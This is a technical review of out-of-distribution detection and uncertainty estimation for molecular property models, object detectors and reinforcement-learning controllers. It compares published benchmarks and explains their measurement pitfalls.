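GotenNet had the lowest error on rare values for seven of the ten properties, but even its error was on average three times as large on rare values as on ordinary ones. A high ratio between the two errors does not always mean a poor model. For the dipole moment, GotenNet's ratio is high because its error on ordinary values was so low, and it had the lowest error of all 15 models on both groups. No model did well on rare values of the properties that depend on electronic structure, and Antoniuk and colleagues suspect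 that the inputs contain too little information about it. Error also rose on measured data. On 4,200 measurements of lipophilicity, a compound's preference for a fatty solvent over water, Chemprop's error rose from 0.46 on ordinary values to 1.05 on rare ones.

Part of this growth comes from the choice of test molecules. Predictions tend to stay inside the range of the training values, so the most extreme molecules get the largest errors. Many of the models still placed these molecules near the ends of the range, which may be enough for choosing candidates to test.

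A detector that examines only structure may find nothing unusual in such cases. In the crystal benchmark *MOOD*, holding out rare values raised the error while detection stayed near chance. Broad pretraining of three chemical language models reduced the error on ordinary molecules by 12% to 35% but hardly changed the error on rare values. Pretraining Chemprop on a different property helped when that property was strongly correlated with the target and hurt when the correlation was weak, so the relevance of the pretraining seems to matter more than its breadth.

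### Uncertainty on new scaffolds

The spread of several predictions for the same molecule can also measure a model's uncertainty. Scalia and colleagues compared three ways of producing these predictions on QM9. An ensemble uses several networks, bootstrapping also trains each of them on a different sample of the data, and dropout runs a single network many times with randomly chosen units switched off. Ensembles and bootstrapping consistently outperformed dropout, but molecules unlike the training data remained difficult for all three.

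Evidential networks need only one run. Besides its prediction, the network outputs three numbers, $\nu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which give two kinds of uncertainty:

$$u_a = \frac{\beta}{\alpha-1}, \qquad u_e = \frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)} = \frac{u_a}{\nu}.$$

The estimate $u_a$ covers noise that more data would not remove, and $u_e$ covers uncertainty due to limited training data. The number $\nu$ acts as a count of relevant evidence, so for unfamiliar molecules it should be low and $u_e$ should be high.

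Gruich and colleagues tested this on BACE, a set of 1,513 molecules that inhibit an enzyme. They trained the network on a random split, then used its uncertainty to distinguish the random test set (ID) from the test set of a scaffold split (OOD). The AUROC was 0.445 for $u_e$, slightly worse than guessing, and 0.675 for the variance from dropout. On CDK2, $u_e$ did better than dropout, with 0.603 against 0.551.

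Their explanation for BACE is that the random test set contains many closely related molecules with very different potencies, which make the network uncertain, while the molecules with new scaffolds belong to more uniform families. The formula shows how this could make $u_e$ lower for new scaffolds. Suppose a familiar molecule has $u_a = 0.6$ and $\nu = 3$, while one with a new scaffold has $u_a = 0.2$ and $\nu = 2$. The network has less evidence about the molecule with the new scaffold, but its $u_e$ is 0.1, compared with 0.2 for the familiar molecule.

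A simpler explanation may be that the network had already trained on most of the molecules that were supposed to be unfamiliar. A random split puts about 80% of all molecules into training, which would include most of the scaffold test set unless someone removed it. The published description of the test does not mention removing it. The result is also less striking than it looks, because with about 150 molecules in each group the standard error of an AUROC near 0.5 is about 0.03.

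Dropout was the better novelty detector on BACE, but it was worse at estimating its own error. Its 90% intervals contained the true potency of only 36% of ordinary test molecules, compared with 73% for the evidential network, so both were overconfident, dropout much more so. An AUROC below 0.5 therefore doesn't prove that the evidential network's uncertainty was useless. If potency is harder to predict among the closely related molecules, the network should be more uncertain about them.

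### Training a detector on pairs of molecules

He, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Molecular Foundation Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested the standard image scores on molecules, using embeddings from two pretrained models. They also proposed Mole-PAIR, a small network that turns an embedding into a novelty score $E$. It trains on pairs of one ID and one OOD molecule, with the loss

$$\mathcal L = -\log \sigma\bigl(\beta\,[E(x_{\text{out}}) - E(x_{\text{in}})]\bigr),$$

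where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and $\beta$ is now a setting that controls how strongly the loss reacts to the gap. With $\beta = 1$, a pair in the right order with a gap of 2 has a loss of 0.13, and the same gap in the wrong order has a loss of 2.13. Training therefore concentrates on wrongly ordered pairs, whose share is exactly what lowers the AUROC. The idea comes from preference training of language models, which learn from pairs of better and worse answers.

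The table shows AUROCs with embeddings from MiniMol, a graph-based model. EC50 measures potency, the HIV data record whether a compound blocks the virus, and ZINC is a collection of purchasable compounds.

| Data and shift | Maximum softmax probability | Energy | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour | Mole-PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EC50, new scaffolds | 0.677 | 0.685 | 0.660 | 0.671 | 0.970 |
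| HIV, new scaffolds | 0.408 | 0.388 | 0.503 | 0.562 | 0.777 |
| ZINC, new scaffolds | 0.359 | 0.359 | 0.638 | 0.636 | 0.614 |
| EC50, new laboratory assays | 0.420 | 0.455 | 0.572 | 0.569 | 0.711 |
| HIV, different size | 0.194 | 0.167 | 0.918 | 0.921 | 1.000 |

The confidence scores were often worse than chance at detecting OOD molecules, because the classifier was more confident about them than about in-distribution ones. In the HIV data, distances detected molecules of unfamiliar size well but those with new scaffolds only moderately well, so the simple method that separates texts from different sources does not work as well there.

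Mole-PAIR's advantage comes largely from training on OOD examples of the same kind of shift as in the test, which the other scores don't use. It is closer to the oracle that Li and colleagues trained on ImageNet embeddings than to a detector for unknown shifts. Its 0.970 on EC50 still shows that the frozen embedding contains a difference that the distance scores miss. Its perfect detection of size is less impressive, since counting atoms should do about as well.

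He and colleagues present the method as a remedy for confident mistakes, which they call chemical hallucination. But the training labels record only which side of the split a molecule is on, so a molecule with a new scaffold would look just as suspicious whether the model predicts its properties well or badly.

### Judging how typical a structure is

A generative model learns what the training molecules look like without using their properties. Diffusion models do this by learning to turn random noise into realistic structures in many small steps. In 2024, Shen and colleagues used a diffusion model to detect unfamiliar molecules by comparing each molecule with the model's reconstruction of it.

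Graber, Armegioiu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Molecular Complexes via Diffusion Models for Irregular Graphs*, apply diffusion to proteins bound to small molecules, called ligands. They trained the model on about 10,500 of these complexes, leaving out seven protein families. Running the model in reverse turns a complex's structure into noise along a fixed path. The calculation along this path gives the complex's log-likelihood, a measure of how typical it is.

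They also trained a separate network, GEMS, on the same complexes to predict how tightly the ligand binds. Across eight test sets, the median log-likelihood had a correlation of −0.88 with GEMS's mean error, so less typical sets tended to have larger errors. This is the most direct evidence that novelty can predict the errors of an independent model, but the correlation has only eight data points and leaves out a ninth set, the carbonic anhydrases. That family was absent from training, yet the likelihood model scored it as more typical than the training data, probably because its ligands are small and simple.

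Graber and colleagues also derive a bound on the error. If $L$ is the negative log-likelihood, with mean $L_{\text{typ}}$ and standard deviation $s$ on ID complexes, and $\phi$ is a rising function that the error never exceeds at a given $L$, then

$$P\bigl(\text{error} > \phi(L_{\text{typ}} + a)\bigr) \le \frac{s^2}{a^2}.$$

For $a = 3s$, the limit is 1/9, or about 11%. But the probability applies only to ID complexes, and whether a useful $\phi$ exists is itself in doubt.

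To recognise the carbonic anhydrases, they added 18 measurements of the path, such as how far it wanders and how abruptly it changes. Unfamiliar complexes tend to follow longer and more erratic paths. The resulting classifier had an AUROC of 0.951 on that family and 0.963 on HIV proteases. It beat the best of five standard detectors applied to GEMS's embeddings in six of eight tests, but on transporter proteins its AUROC was only 0.639, compared with 0.919 for the best standard detector. The path can be measured without OOD data, but the classifier needs OOD examples because it compares their density with that of ID examples in the space of measurements.

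*Multi-Domain Distribution Learning for De Novo Drug Design* (Schneuing, Igashov and colleagues, 2025) builds an uncertainty estimate into a model that designs new ligands. Each atom gets its own uncertainty value, so one unusual atom can stand out even if the average over the molecule looks normal.

### Activity cliffs

Most evidence linking structural novelty to error concerns groups, such as new scaffolds or whole protein families. Predicting the error for a single molecule is harder, partly because a molecule that resembles the training data can still have surprising properties. A small change in structure sometimes causes a large change in activity, which chemists call an activity cliff. Suppose a new molecule has a similarity of 0.9 to a training molecule with a potency of 8 on the usual logarithmic scale, but has a potency of only 6. A model that predicts about 8 overestimates its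 potency a hundredfold, and any score based on structural distance will rate the molecule as safe. The networks in an ensemble may all make the same mistake, since they learned from the same neighbour.

Gruich and colleagues measure how reliably similar molecules in a dataset have similar values. They take the difference between each test molecule's value and that of its most similar training molecule, then divide the median difference by the standard deviation of the training values. If the values are normally distributed, picking a training molecule at random would give about 0.95. For BACE, the ratio is 0.30, so a typical test molecule and its most similar training molecule differ in potency by a factor of about 2.5.

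Two other datasets have similar scores for different reasons. In FreeSolv, which records the energies of molecules dissolving in water, the score is 0.76 and the median similarity to the closest training molecule is only 0.20, so a novelty score would give a warning. In NCI-60, which records how strongly compounds slow the growth of cancer cells, the score is 0.78 although the median similarity is 0.61. Related compounds can act on cells through different mechanisms, so a compound's effect is hard to predict from that of a close relative.

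When Gruich and colleagues adjusted each prediction using the measured values of the five most similar training molecules, the error fell by 6.9% on BACE and 2.9% on NCI-60 but rose by 4.9% on FreeSolv. Similar molecules are therefore useful on average, even where individual ones are unreliable. A median also hides rare activity cliffs, where similar molecules have very different values, and Gruich and colleagues warn that the correction helps less than the score predicts in datasets with many cliffs.

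## What tests on object detectors count as success

An object detector may return nothing, leaving no prediction to score, whereas a property model returns a number for every molecule. If a moose stands in the road, a detector trained on traffic may label it as a pedestrian, or it may draw no box around it, which leaves the rest of the system with no sign that anything is there.

### How objects disappear before scoring

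A detector produces many candidate boxes, usually about a thousand per picture, each with a score for every known class. It drops the candidates whose best score is below a confidence threshold. Many designs then remove boxes that largely duplicate a more confident one. The detector outputs the remaining boxes with their labels.

Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *FindMeIfYouCan*, explain why detectors often draw no box around unknown objects. Training teaches a detector to find the known classes and ignore everything else, and developers usually choose the confidence threshold that gives the best results on known objects. A post-hoc score is then computed only for the boxes that pass this threshold. If the best candidate for a fox is "dog" with a confidence of 0.3, and the threshold is 0.5, the detector discards the box and no post-hoc score can flag the fox. Attackers can also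 make detectors miss objects, for example with printed patches.

### The VOS benchmark

*VOS* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced a training method and the benchmark that most later work uses. The ID data are either PASCAL VOC, everyday photographs with 20 labelled classes, or BDD100K, driving scenes with ten. The OOD pictures come from two larger collections, COCO and OpenImages, and Du and colleagues checked by hand that none contained a known class. Any box the detector predicts in an OOD picture is therefore a mistake and counts as OOD, while every box it predicts in an ID test picture counts as ID. AUROC and FPR95 then measure how well the scores separate the two groups.

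The training method, also called VOS, creates artificial outliers in the embedding space. Like the Mahalanobis score, it models the embeddings of each class as a Gaussian with a shared covariance. It draws 10,000 random points from each Gaussian and keeps the least likely one as an outlier. The detector then learns to separate outliers from real objects by their energy:

$$E = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k e^{z_k}, \qquad \mathcal L = \mathbb E_{\text{outliers}}\bigl[-\log \sigma(\phi(E))\bigr] + \mathbb E_{\text{objects}}\bigl[-\log\bigl(1-\sigma(\phi(E))\bigr)\bigr].$$

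Here $z_k$ are the logits of one box, $w_k$ are learned class weights, $\phi$ is a small network and $\sigma$ maps the output of $\phi$ to the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls when outliers get high values of $\phi(E)$ and real objects get low ones. The detector trains on this loss alongside its ordinary one.

With VOC as ID data and COCO as OOD data, VOS reached an AUROC of 0.887, compared with 0.837 for the plain energy score. VOS also lowered FPR95 from 56.9% to 47.5%, and the detector found known objects as well as it did without VOS. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 0.593 on this pair but 0.849 with BDD100K as ID data.

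### Known objects and pictures without boxes

Montoya and colleagues re-inspected the OOD pictures and found that many contained known classes. People or parts of people appeared in 106 pictures and dining tables in 142, often without labels. If a detector correctly labels one of these people and the box is accepted as in-distribution based on its score, the benchmark counts the detection as an error.

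The results exclude many other pictures because the detector drew no box in them. An ordinary detector trained on VOC drew no box in 27% of the OpenImages pictures and 36% of the COCO pictures. For one trained on BDD100K, the shares were 59% and 45%. AUROC and FPR95 therefore don't depend on whether these pictures contain objects that the detector missed. VOS training reduced the shares by only three to six percentage points.

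Montoya and colleagues removed the overlapping pictures, added new ones and sorted the resulting set by how similar the pictures are to the ID data. For VOC, "near" pictures contain objects such as zebras, which resemble horses, or laptops, which resemble televisions, while "far" pictures contain less similar objects. They call the OOD pictures for BDD100K "farther" because everyday photographs differ even more from driving scenes.

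Some tests use measures from open-set detection, where detectors must find unknown objects and flag them as unknown. A box matches an object if their intersection over union (the area they share divided by the area they cover together) is at least 0.5. The system can flag a labelled unknown object as unknown, mistake it for a known class, or ignore it. Unknown recall is the share of these objects that it flags as unknown.

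### Scoring single boxes

Applying image-classification scores to a detector requires each box's logits and embedding. Faster R-CNN, an older design, computes an embedding for each proposed region and passes it through a final layer to get logits. RT-DETR, a transformer, produces one vector for each candidate object. The formulas for whole images therefore work unchanged, but give one score per box instead of one per image. Montoya and colleagues set the score's threshold to accept 95% of the boxes on ID data.

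YOLOv8 is fully convolutional and has no final layer that takes one embedding per object, so only scores based on the output could be applied directly. These were the maximum softmax probability, the energy and GEN, which measures how widely the class probabilities are spread. Montoya and colleagues partly got around this limit with a score called LaRD, which takes the part of an earlier activation map under the box, averages it into one vector and measures how unusual that vector is.

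Which score worked best depended heavily on the detector. On near COCO pictures, the energy score flagged 24.8% of unknown objects with Faster R-CNN and none with RT-DETR.

### High AUROC, few objects found

Suppose a test contains 100 unknown objects. Detector A draws boxes around 10 of them, and its score flags 9 of those boxes as unknown. Detector B draws boxes around 60, and its score flags 27. A could have an AUROC of 0.97 and B only 0.85, even though B finds three times as many unknown objects, because AUROC measures only how well the score ranks the boxes each detector draws. A could find at most 10 of the unknown objects even with a perfect score. But B also gives 33 of them a wrong label, compared with one for A, so which detector is safer depends on whether wrong labels or ignored objects do more harm.

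Montoya and colleagues report a real case more extreme than detector A. With Faster R-CNN trained on BDD100K and tested on OpenImages, LaRD had an AUROC of 0.977 but flagged only 3.4% of the unknown objects. The detector misclassified another 0.6% as known classes and missed the remaining 96%.

The table shows what happened to the unknown objects in COCO pictures. The last column is the remainder after the two columns before it.

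| Detector, training data | OOD pictures | Score | AUROC | Flagged | Mistaken for known | Ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, VOC | Near | GEN | 0.874 | 26.1% | 14.3% | 59.6% |
| Faster R-CNN, VOC | Far | GEN | 0.845 | 11.0% | 8.7% | 80.3% |
| Faster R-CNN, BDD100K | Farther | LaRD | 0.966 | 4.2% | 0.7% | 95.1% |
| YOLOv8, VOC | Near | GEN | 0.813 | 16.5% | 27.2% | 56.3% |
| YOLOv8, VOC | Far | GEN | 0.795 | 10.1% | 14.2% | 75.7% |
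| YOLOv8, BDD100K | Farther | GEN | 0.638 | 1.7% | 3.9% | 94.4% |
| RT-DETR, VOC | Near | Mahalanobis | 0.966 | 22.8% | 0.9% | 76.3% |
| RT-DETR, VOC | Far | Mahalanobis | 0.872 | 6.6% | 0.7% | 92.7% |
| RT-DETR, BDD100K | Farther | Mahalanobis | 0.991 | 25.0% | 0.2% | 74.8% |

On average across detectors and scores, the systems correctly identified about 14% of unknown objects in near pictures. In farther pictures, they identified an average of about 9% with scores that use only internal activations and about 3% with scores that use the output, alone or together with the embedding.

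This reverses the usual order in image classification, where near OOD inputs are harder. A detector can flag an unknown object only if the object looks enough like a known class to get a box. Detectors often mistake a zebra for a horse, but a toaster resembles nothing in a driving dataset. As in image classification, near objects that do get a box are still easier to confuse with known ones. The comparison between near and far pictures is cleaner evidence for the reversal, because the farther pictures also involve a detector trained on different data.

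RT-DETR is an exception in the last row, probably because Montoya and colleagues started from a version pretrained on COCO. That version had already learned to draw boxes around many objects that the test treats as unknown. RT-DETR's results account for much of the 9% average, since the comparable scores on Faster R-CNN flagged only 1% to 6% of the objects in farther pictures.

### Incomplete labels

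Open-set measures have their own weakness, as Montoya and colleagues acknowledge. They depend on complete labels, which these pictures lack. If a detector correctly flags an unlabelled lamp as unknown, the flag counts as a false alarm. Recall is measured only on the labelled objects, so it may not reflect how well the detector finds the rest. AUROC needs no labels for the OOD objects, as long as the pictures contain no known classes.

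This problem may explain part of the low precision in farther pictures, where only about a fifth of Faster R-CNN's flagged boxes matched a labelled object. It cannot explain the low recall, because the ignored objects in the table all had labels. Montoya and colleagues recommend reporting both kinds of measure. Across their experiments, AUROC correlated moderately with unknown recall but not with precision.

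Recall also treats every unknown object as equally important. A car has to notice a sofa on the motorway but can safely ignore a handbag on the pavement, so a low recall does not show how often the car would be in danger.

### Training detectors to draw the missing boxes

Lowering the confidence threshold would leave more boxes to score, but more false ones too. Another approach is to change what the detector learns to find. *Dream-Box* (Isaac-Medina and Breckon, 2025) used an image generator to replace known objects in training pictures with strange versions of them, then trained the part of Faster R-CNN that proposes regions to treat these as objects. Its AUROC on COCO was 0.804, below the 0.890 the paper lists for VOS. The paper used only the original measures, which don't show whether the detector found additional objects.

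In *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to add unusual objects, such as penguins, to street scenes, then trained detectors to draw boxes around them and label them as an extra class. VOS only teaches a detector how to classify a box, not where to draw one. The table compares the two methods on three sets of real road pictures. In the first row, the detector was trained only on known classes, and every box it draws counts as an unknown object, even a box around a car.

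| Method | RoadObstacle, found | False boxes | RoadAnomaly, found | False boxes | LostAndFound, found | False boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known classes only | 25.5% | 144 | 60.9% | 6,772 | 28.7% | 3,932 |
| VOS | 2.9% | 17 | 39.8% | 2,359 | 17.3% | 921 |
| Added objects | 85.2% | 471 | 57.3% | 1,222 | 64.6% | 2,565 |

The new method found many more objects on two of the three sets, but on average at least half of its boxes for unknown objects were false in every set except RoadObstacle, where just under half were. It also requires retraining and slightly reduces accuracy on known classes. The researchers added 90 kinds of object to the training data, 20 of which also occur in the test pictures. Removing those 20 lowered average precision, which combines recall with the share of correct boxes, by at most 1.5 points for one of the detectors, so most of the gain did not depend on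 having seen the same kinds of object.

Open-world detectors, which label unknown objects as such and can learn their names later, have also improved. *NEST* (2026) reports finding 42.5% of unknown objects on one test, compared with 14.4% for an earlier detector, but only 29.8% compared with 28.7% on another. Part of the gain came from devoting more of the 100 predictions allowed per picture to unknown objects. When both detectors made the same number of such predictions, NEST still found 1.2 to 1.6 times as many unknown objects.

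### Detectors that take their classes from text

Open-vocabulary detectors search a picture for whatever a text prompt names, so they aren't limited to the classes they were trained on. Ilyas and colleagues tested one of them, Grounding DINO, without training it on street scenes. Its average precision on RoadObstacle was 48.3, close to the 48.7 of a conventional detector trained with added objects. This supports the view that broad pretraining provides much of what detection needs. Further training with the added objects raised Grounding DINO's average precision to 54.3.

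The prompt is still hard to choose, because nobody can name an unknown object in advance. When Ilyas and colleagues trained Grounding DINO with "anomaly" instead of "OOD" as the name of the extra class, average precision rose from 21.4 to 26.9 on RoadAnomaly but fell from 27.4 to 25.7 on LostAndFound. Su, Huang and Chen (2026) report in *OOVDet* that text-prompted detectors given a short list of classes often assign an unlisted object to a similar listed class with high confidence. To address this, they apply the idea behind VOS to text, creating artificial prompts in unlikely regions around the embeddings of the listed classes. They report gains of 4.77% to 8.70% in recall of unlisted objects.

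*SAM3-O2D2* (Görnhardt, Bartels and Fingscheidt, 2026) uses SAM3, a text-driven model, to check the boxes of an ordinary detector. If the detector labels an elephant as a cow, the system prompts SAM3 to find cows and flags the box when SAM3 finds none there. On the VOS benchmark, this method reached AUROCs between 0.946 and 0.985 without training on the in-distribution data.

The benchmark's rules still distort such results. At the threshold that accepts 95% of the boxes in VOC pictures, detector mistakes, such as wrong labels or boxes around nothing, made up 4.73 of the 5 percentage points rejected. A system meant to catch failures should reject those boxes, but the benchmark counts each rejection as an error. It also counted an error when SAM3 correctly confirmed a bottle, a known class, in one OpenImages picture.

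The detector that SAM3 checks drew no box in 37% to 76% of the OOD pictures, depending on the datasets. Görnhardt and colleagues mention this as an advantage, because SAM3's detection step does not have to run on those pictures. In another test, on scenes that mix known and unknown objects, the AUROC was 0.941. That test, too, covers only objects the detector had drawn a box around.

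## Whether a score at one moment reveals a fault in a control loop

A controller's actions, unlike an object detector's boxes, change what its sensors record next. Each reading may therefore look normal on its own even when there is a fault, and the fault may show only in how one reading follows another.

### States, actions and dynamics

Lunar Lander is a simple simulated task in which a spacecraft has to land gently between two markers. Its state at each moment consists of eight numbers: its position and velocity (two numbers each), its tilt, its rate of rotation, and whether each of its two legs touches the ground. The policy can fire the left, main or right engine, or do nothing. The dynamics are the rule that determines the next state from the current state and action. Policies for such tasks usually come from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which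 actions earn the most reward.

Suppose the main engine loses half its power. At first the lander's height and speed are normal, and only the effect of firing the engine has changed. The lander then falls faster than usual, the policy fires the engine more often, and the lander reaches combinations of height and speed that were rare in training. Both the fault and the policy's response produce these unusual states, and a detector that examines only states can't detect the fault until they occur.

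*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) calls a fault sensory if it changes only what the policy observes, and semantic if it changes the dynamics. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) also separates changed dynamics from unfamiliar states. An agent can enter states that training hardly covered while the dynamics stay the same, so a detector of changed dynamics may give no warning.

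### State, window and prediction error

Detectors for controllers mostly use one of three signals. The Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual the current state is. Here it uses the raw sensor readings, so it can include information that the policy's network discards. Time-series features describe a window of recent states, for example by the mean, spread and step-to-step change of each reading. A dynamics model, trained on normal runs, predicts the next state from the current state and action, and its prediction error is the score.

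Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, introduced the best-known detector of the last kind. It uses several networks, each of which predicts a range of possible next states. If $\hat x_{t+1}^{(m,k)}$ is the $k$-th state drawn from network $m$, and $x_{t+1}$ is the state that actually follows, the score is

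$$\text{score}_t = \min_{m,k} \lVert x_{t+1} - \hat x_{t+1}^{(m,k)} \rVert_2^2.$$

Taking the minimum keeps the score low as long as one prediction comes close, so ordinary randomness rarely raises it.

For example, a lander descending at a speed of 1.0 fires its main engine, which should slow it to 0.9, but the next reading is still 1.0. That speed is common, and so is a steady speed over several steps. Only a detector that takes the action into account can reveal the fault.

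### Eight detectors and nine faults

In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) compared eight detectors on Lunar Lander, with one policy that had mastered the task. They fitted the detectors on 30 normal runs of up to 500 steps. For each of nine faults, they tested 20 runs in which the fault began at step 166, which left 334 steps to detect it. The table gives averages over the nine faults. The delay is the number of steps from the start of the fault to the first alarm, and it counts as 334 if no alarm comes.

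| Detector | What it measures | AUROC | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics model | Error in predicting the next state | 0.874 | 271.9 |
| Time-series features | Statistics of a window of states | 0.839 | 49.2 |
| Kernel density | How common similar states were in normal runs | 0.730 | 163.1 |
| Ensemble disagreement | Spread of several predictions of the next state | 0.720 | 131.6 |
| Autoencoder | Error in compressing and rebuilding the input | 0.705 | 130.3 |
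| Mahalanobis distance | Distance from the mean state | 0.649 | 108.9 |
| Lyapunov divergence | How fast a run separates from a similar normal one | 0.539 | 261.6 |
| Cumulative sum | Accumulated deviation from the normal mean | 0.495 | 145.5 |

These averages hide large differences between faults. The next table shows the detector with the highest AUROC for each one.

| Fault | Best detector | AUROC | Delay |
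|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in the readings | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| Readings dropping to zero | Time-series features | 0.998 | 0.9 |
| Readings shuffled in time | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.0 |
| Sudden shift of all readings | Kernel density | 0.997 | 0.0 |
| Engine repeating an old action | Kernel density | 0.919 | 45.3 |
| Larger movements | Dynamics model | 0.927 | 297.3 |
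| Gradually larger movements | Dynamics model | 0.869 | 326.1 |
| Delayed readings | Dynamics model | 0.697 | 322.8 |
| Larger movements only when the main engine fires | Dynamics model | 0.636 | 334.0 |

The near-perfect results all concern faults in the readings. Mittag and colleagues added these faults to recordings of normal runs, so the policy never reacted to them. In a real lander, noisy readings would change the policy's actions and therefore the flight. The results therefore measure how recognisable a corrupted recording is. Delayed readings are much harder to detect because each one is a genuine state from up to ten steps earlier.

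When the fault makes the engine repeat an old action, the recording lists the action the policy commanded, not the one the engine carried out. Kernel density does best because the fault soon pushes the lander into rare states, so it detects the fault's consequences but doesn't identify the cause.

The low AUROC for the main-engine fault may come partly from the labels. The benchmark counts every step after the fault begins as anomalous, even when the main engine is off. Suppose the engine fires on a quarter of these steps, and a detector separates that quarter perfectly from normal steps but scores the rest the same way as normal steps. Its AUROC would be 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625, close to the 0.636 in the table. The labels also don't record whether the lander still lands safely, so the benchmark does not test whether a detector can predict failure.

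### Comparing scores from the same moment

To compute an AUROC, researchers need normal scores to compare with the faulty ones. If they take them from the same run before the fault begins, they are comparing early steps with late ones, and a detector that only counted steps would look perfect, as in the LIBERO robot tests.

Lyapunov divergence had a similar problem. Its AUROC was 0.901 when Mittag and colleagues compared late steps with early steps of the same run, and still 0.812 when they labelled the late steps of fault-free runs as faulty. When they compared each faulty score with the score at the same time step of a matching fault-free run, the AUROC fell to 0.539, so the detector had mostly been tracking time. The dynamics model's AUROC fell only from 0.935 to 0.874.

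The same error can exaggerate the value of a new method. In a follow-up with more tasks, *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew tested how much a detector gains from knowing the policy's action. In a pilot with one policy and no matching, the gain in AUROC appeared to be 0.09. With matching and ten policies per task, it was 0.010. A small gain is plausible because these policies nearly always choose the same action in the same state, so the action adds little information.

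Matching is possible only in tests, because a real flight has no fault-free copy. A deployed detector can instead compare each score with the usual mean and spread at that time step, much as the conformal thresholds for robots change during a task. In the follow-up, this shortened the delay by about 16 steps compared with using one mean and spread for the whole run.

### Good ranking and late alarms

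The dynamics model was the best at ranking faulty steps but took 272 of the 334 available steps to raise an alarm. Mittag and colleagues set its threshold at its highest score on any held-out normal step. Many faulty scores exceeded the normal score at the same moment but stayed below the threshold. The average delay was 115 steps even for the fault it detected fastest.

When movements became larger, the detector using time-series features had an AUROC of 0.899, compared with 0.927 for the dynamics model, but it raised an alarm after 27 steps instead of 297. An operator might therefore prefer a detector with a slightly lower AUROC if it detects faults sooner.

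With a looser threshold, the dynamics model detects faults much sooner. In the follow-up, Mittag and colleagues set the threshold so that about 5% of normal steps exceeded it, and the average delay was 12.5 steps. However, the faults in that average were easier to detect, and a 5% rate means about 25 false alarms in a normal run of 500 steps. A detector that flagged 5% of steps at random would raise its first alarm after about 20 steps, so a delay of 12.5 steps is weaker evidence of fast detection than it appears.

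### Adding up small deviations

A cumulative sum can detect a change that is too small to notice at any single step. It adds up deviations from the normal mean:

$$g_t = \max(0,\; g_{t-1} + e_t - \nu - k).$$

Here $e_t$ is the quantity the detector monitors, $\nu$ is its normal mean, and $k$ is an allowance that stops small fluctuations from adding up. Suppose $\nu$ is 1.0, $k$ is 0.2 and a fault raises the readings to 1.3. Each step then adds 0.1, and the sum reaches a threshold of 2 after 20 steps. A single reading of 1.8 adds only 0.6, and the sum returns to zero after three normal readings.

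The cumulative sum had the lowest average AUROC in OOD-RL-Bench, although it should suit lasting faults such as gradually larger movements. The method assumes that normal readings vary around a fixed mean, but a lander's height and speed change throughout a normal descent. If part of a normal landing adds 0.3 per step, the sum reaches 15 after 50 steps without a fault. A fault that adds another 0.1 per step raises it to 20, but two normal landings may differ by more than 5. On fault-free runs, the cumulative sum separated late steps from early ones with an AUROC of 0.637. It also misses faults that leave the mean unchanged, such as readings shuffled in time.

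Results from the follow-up fit this explanation. The cumulative sum had an AUROC of 0.860 to 0.884 on three simulated walking or running robots, whose movements repeat, but 0.585 to 0.637 on Lunar Lander and two other tasks. Its delay still averaged 182.5 steps over all six tasks.

### Earlier benchmarks and DEXTER

Researchers began building benchmarks for such detectors only recently. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro's *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) changed gravity in simulated pole-balancing and pendulum tasks and corrupted the images in the video game Pong. Danesh and Fern's *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (2021) mainly tested changes in dynamics, such as wind or an altered body, but also sensor faults. Haider and colleagues added tests with corrupted actions.

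Nasvytis and colleagues objected that the noise in these tests was independent from one step to the next. A smudge on a camera lens instead causes similar errors again and again. In their tests, noise was present from the start, and the fault changed only how successive errors were related. One version used

$$n_t = \varphi\, n_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t,$$

where $n_t$ is the noise at step $t$, $\varepsilon_t$ is a new random error, and $\varphi$ is the share of the previous noise that carries over. With $\varphi = 0.95$, most of each error repeats at the next step. A detector that scores one step at a time may find nothing unusual, because the size of each error is ordinary.

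The detector DEXTER takes the last ten values of each reading and computes hundreds of statistics from them, such as the number of peaks and the correlation between successive values. It scores these statistics with isolation forests, which are sets of random decision trees that separate unusual points from the rest in a few splits, and averages the scores over all readings. In the simplest test, DEXTER had an AUROC of 0.89 and the dynamics model had 0.51. A version that adds up DEXTER's scores over time raised an alarm after 19.8 steps on average, while the dynamics model with the same rule raised no alarm in the 200 steps of a run. Adding up the scores works well in this test because the normal noise has a fixed mean.

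The dynamics model was better at detecting sudden, severe faults. When strong noise disturbed the actions in pole balancing, its AUROC was 0.98 and its delay 1.7 steps, compared with 0.55 and 69.4 steps for DEXTER. With mild noise, DEXTER had the higher AUROC, 0.75 compared with 0.66. A window needs several steps to collect evidence, but it can reveal a pattern that no single step contains.

*DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) replaces DEXTER's 794 statistics with two: the mean of the window and the similarity of the latest value to the earlier ones. The paper reports about 600 times less computation and an average gain of 5 percentage points in accuracy, so most of DEXTER's statistics were probably unnecessary.

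### Beyond one lander

OOD-RL-Bench tested one policy on one simulated task, Lunar Lander, with eight readings, so it cannot show whether its ranking of detectors holds for other policies, robots with many joints, camera images or real sensors. The follow-up tested fifteen detectors on six simulated tasks, with ten policies for each task. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance ranged from 0.645 on a swinging two-link arm to 0.959 on a humanoid robot, so its poor result on Lunar Lander does not apply to control in general. However, only four of the nine faults met the benchmark's conditions on every task. Delayed readings and the fault tied to one action, the two hardest faults in the first study, remain untested on four of the six tasks.

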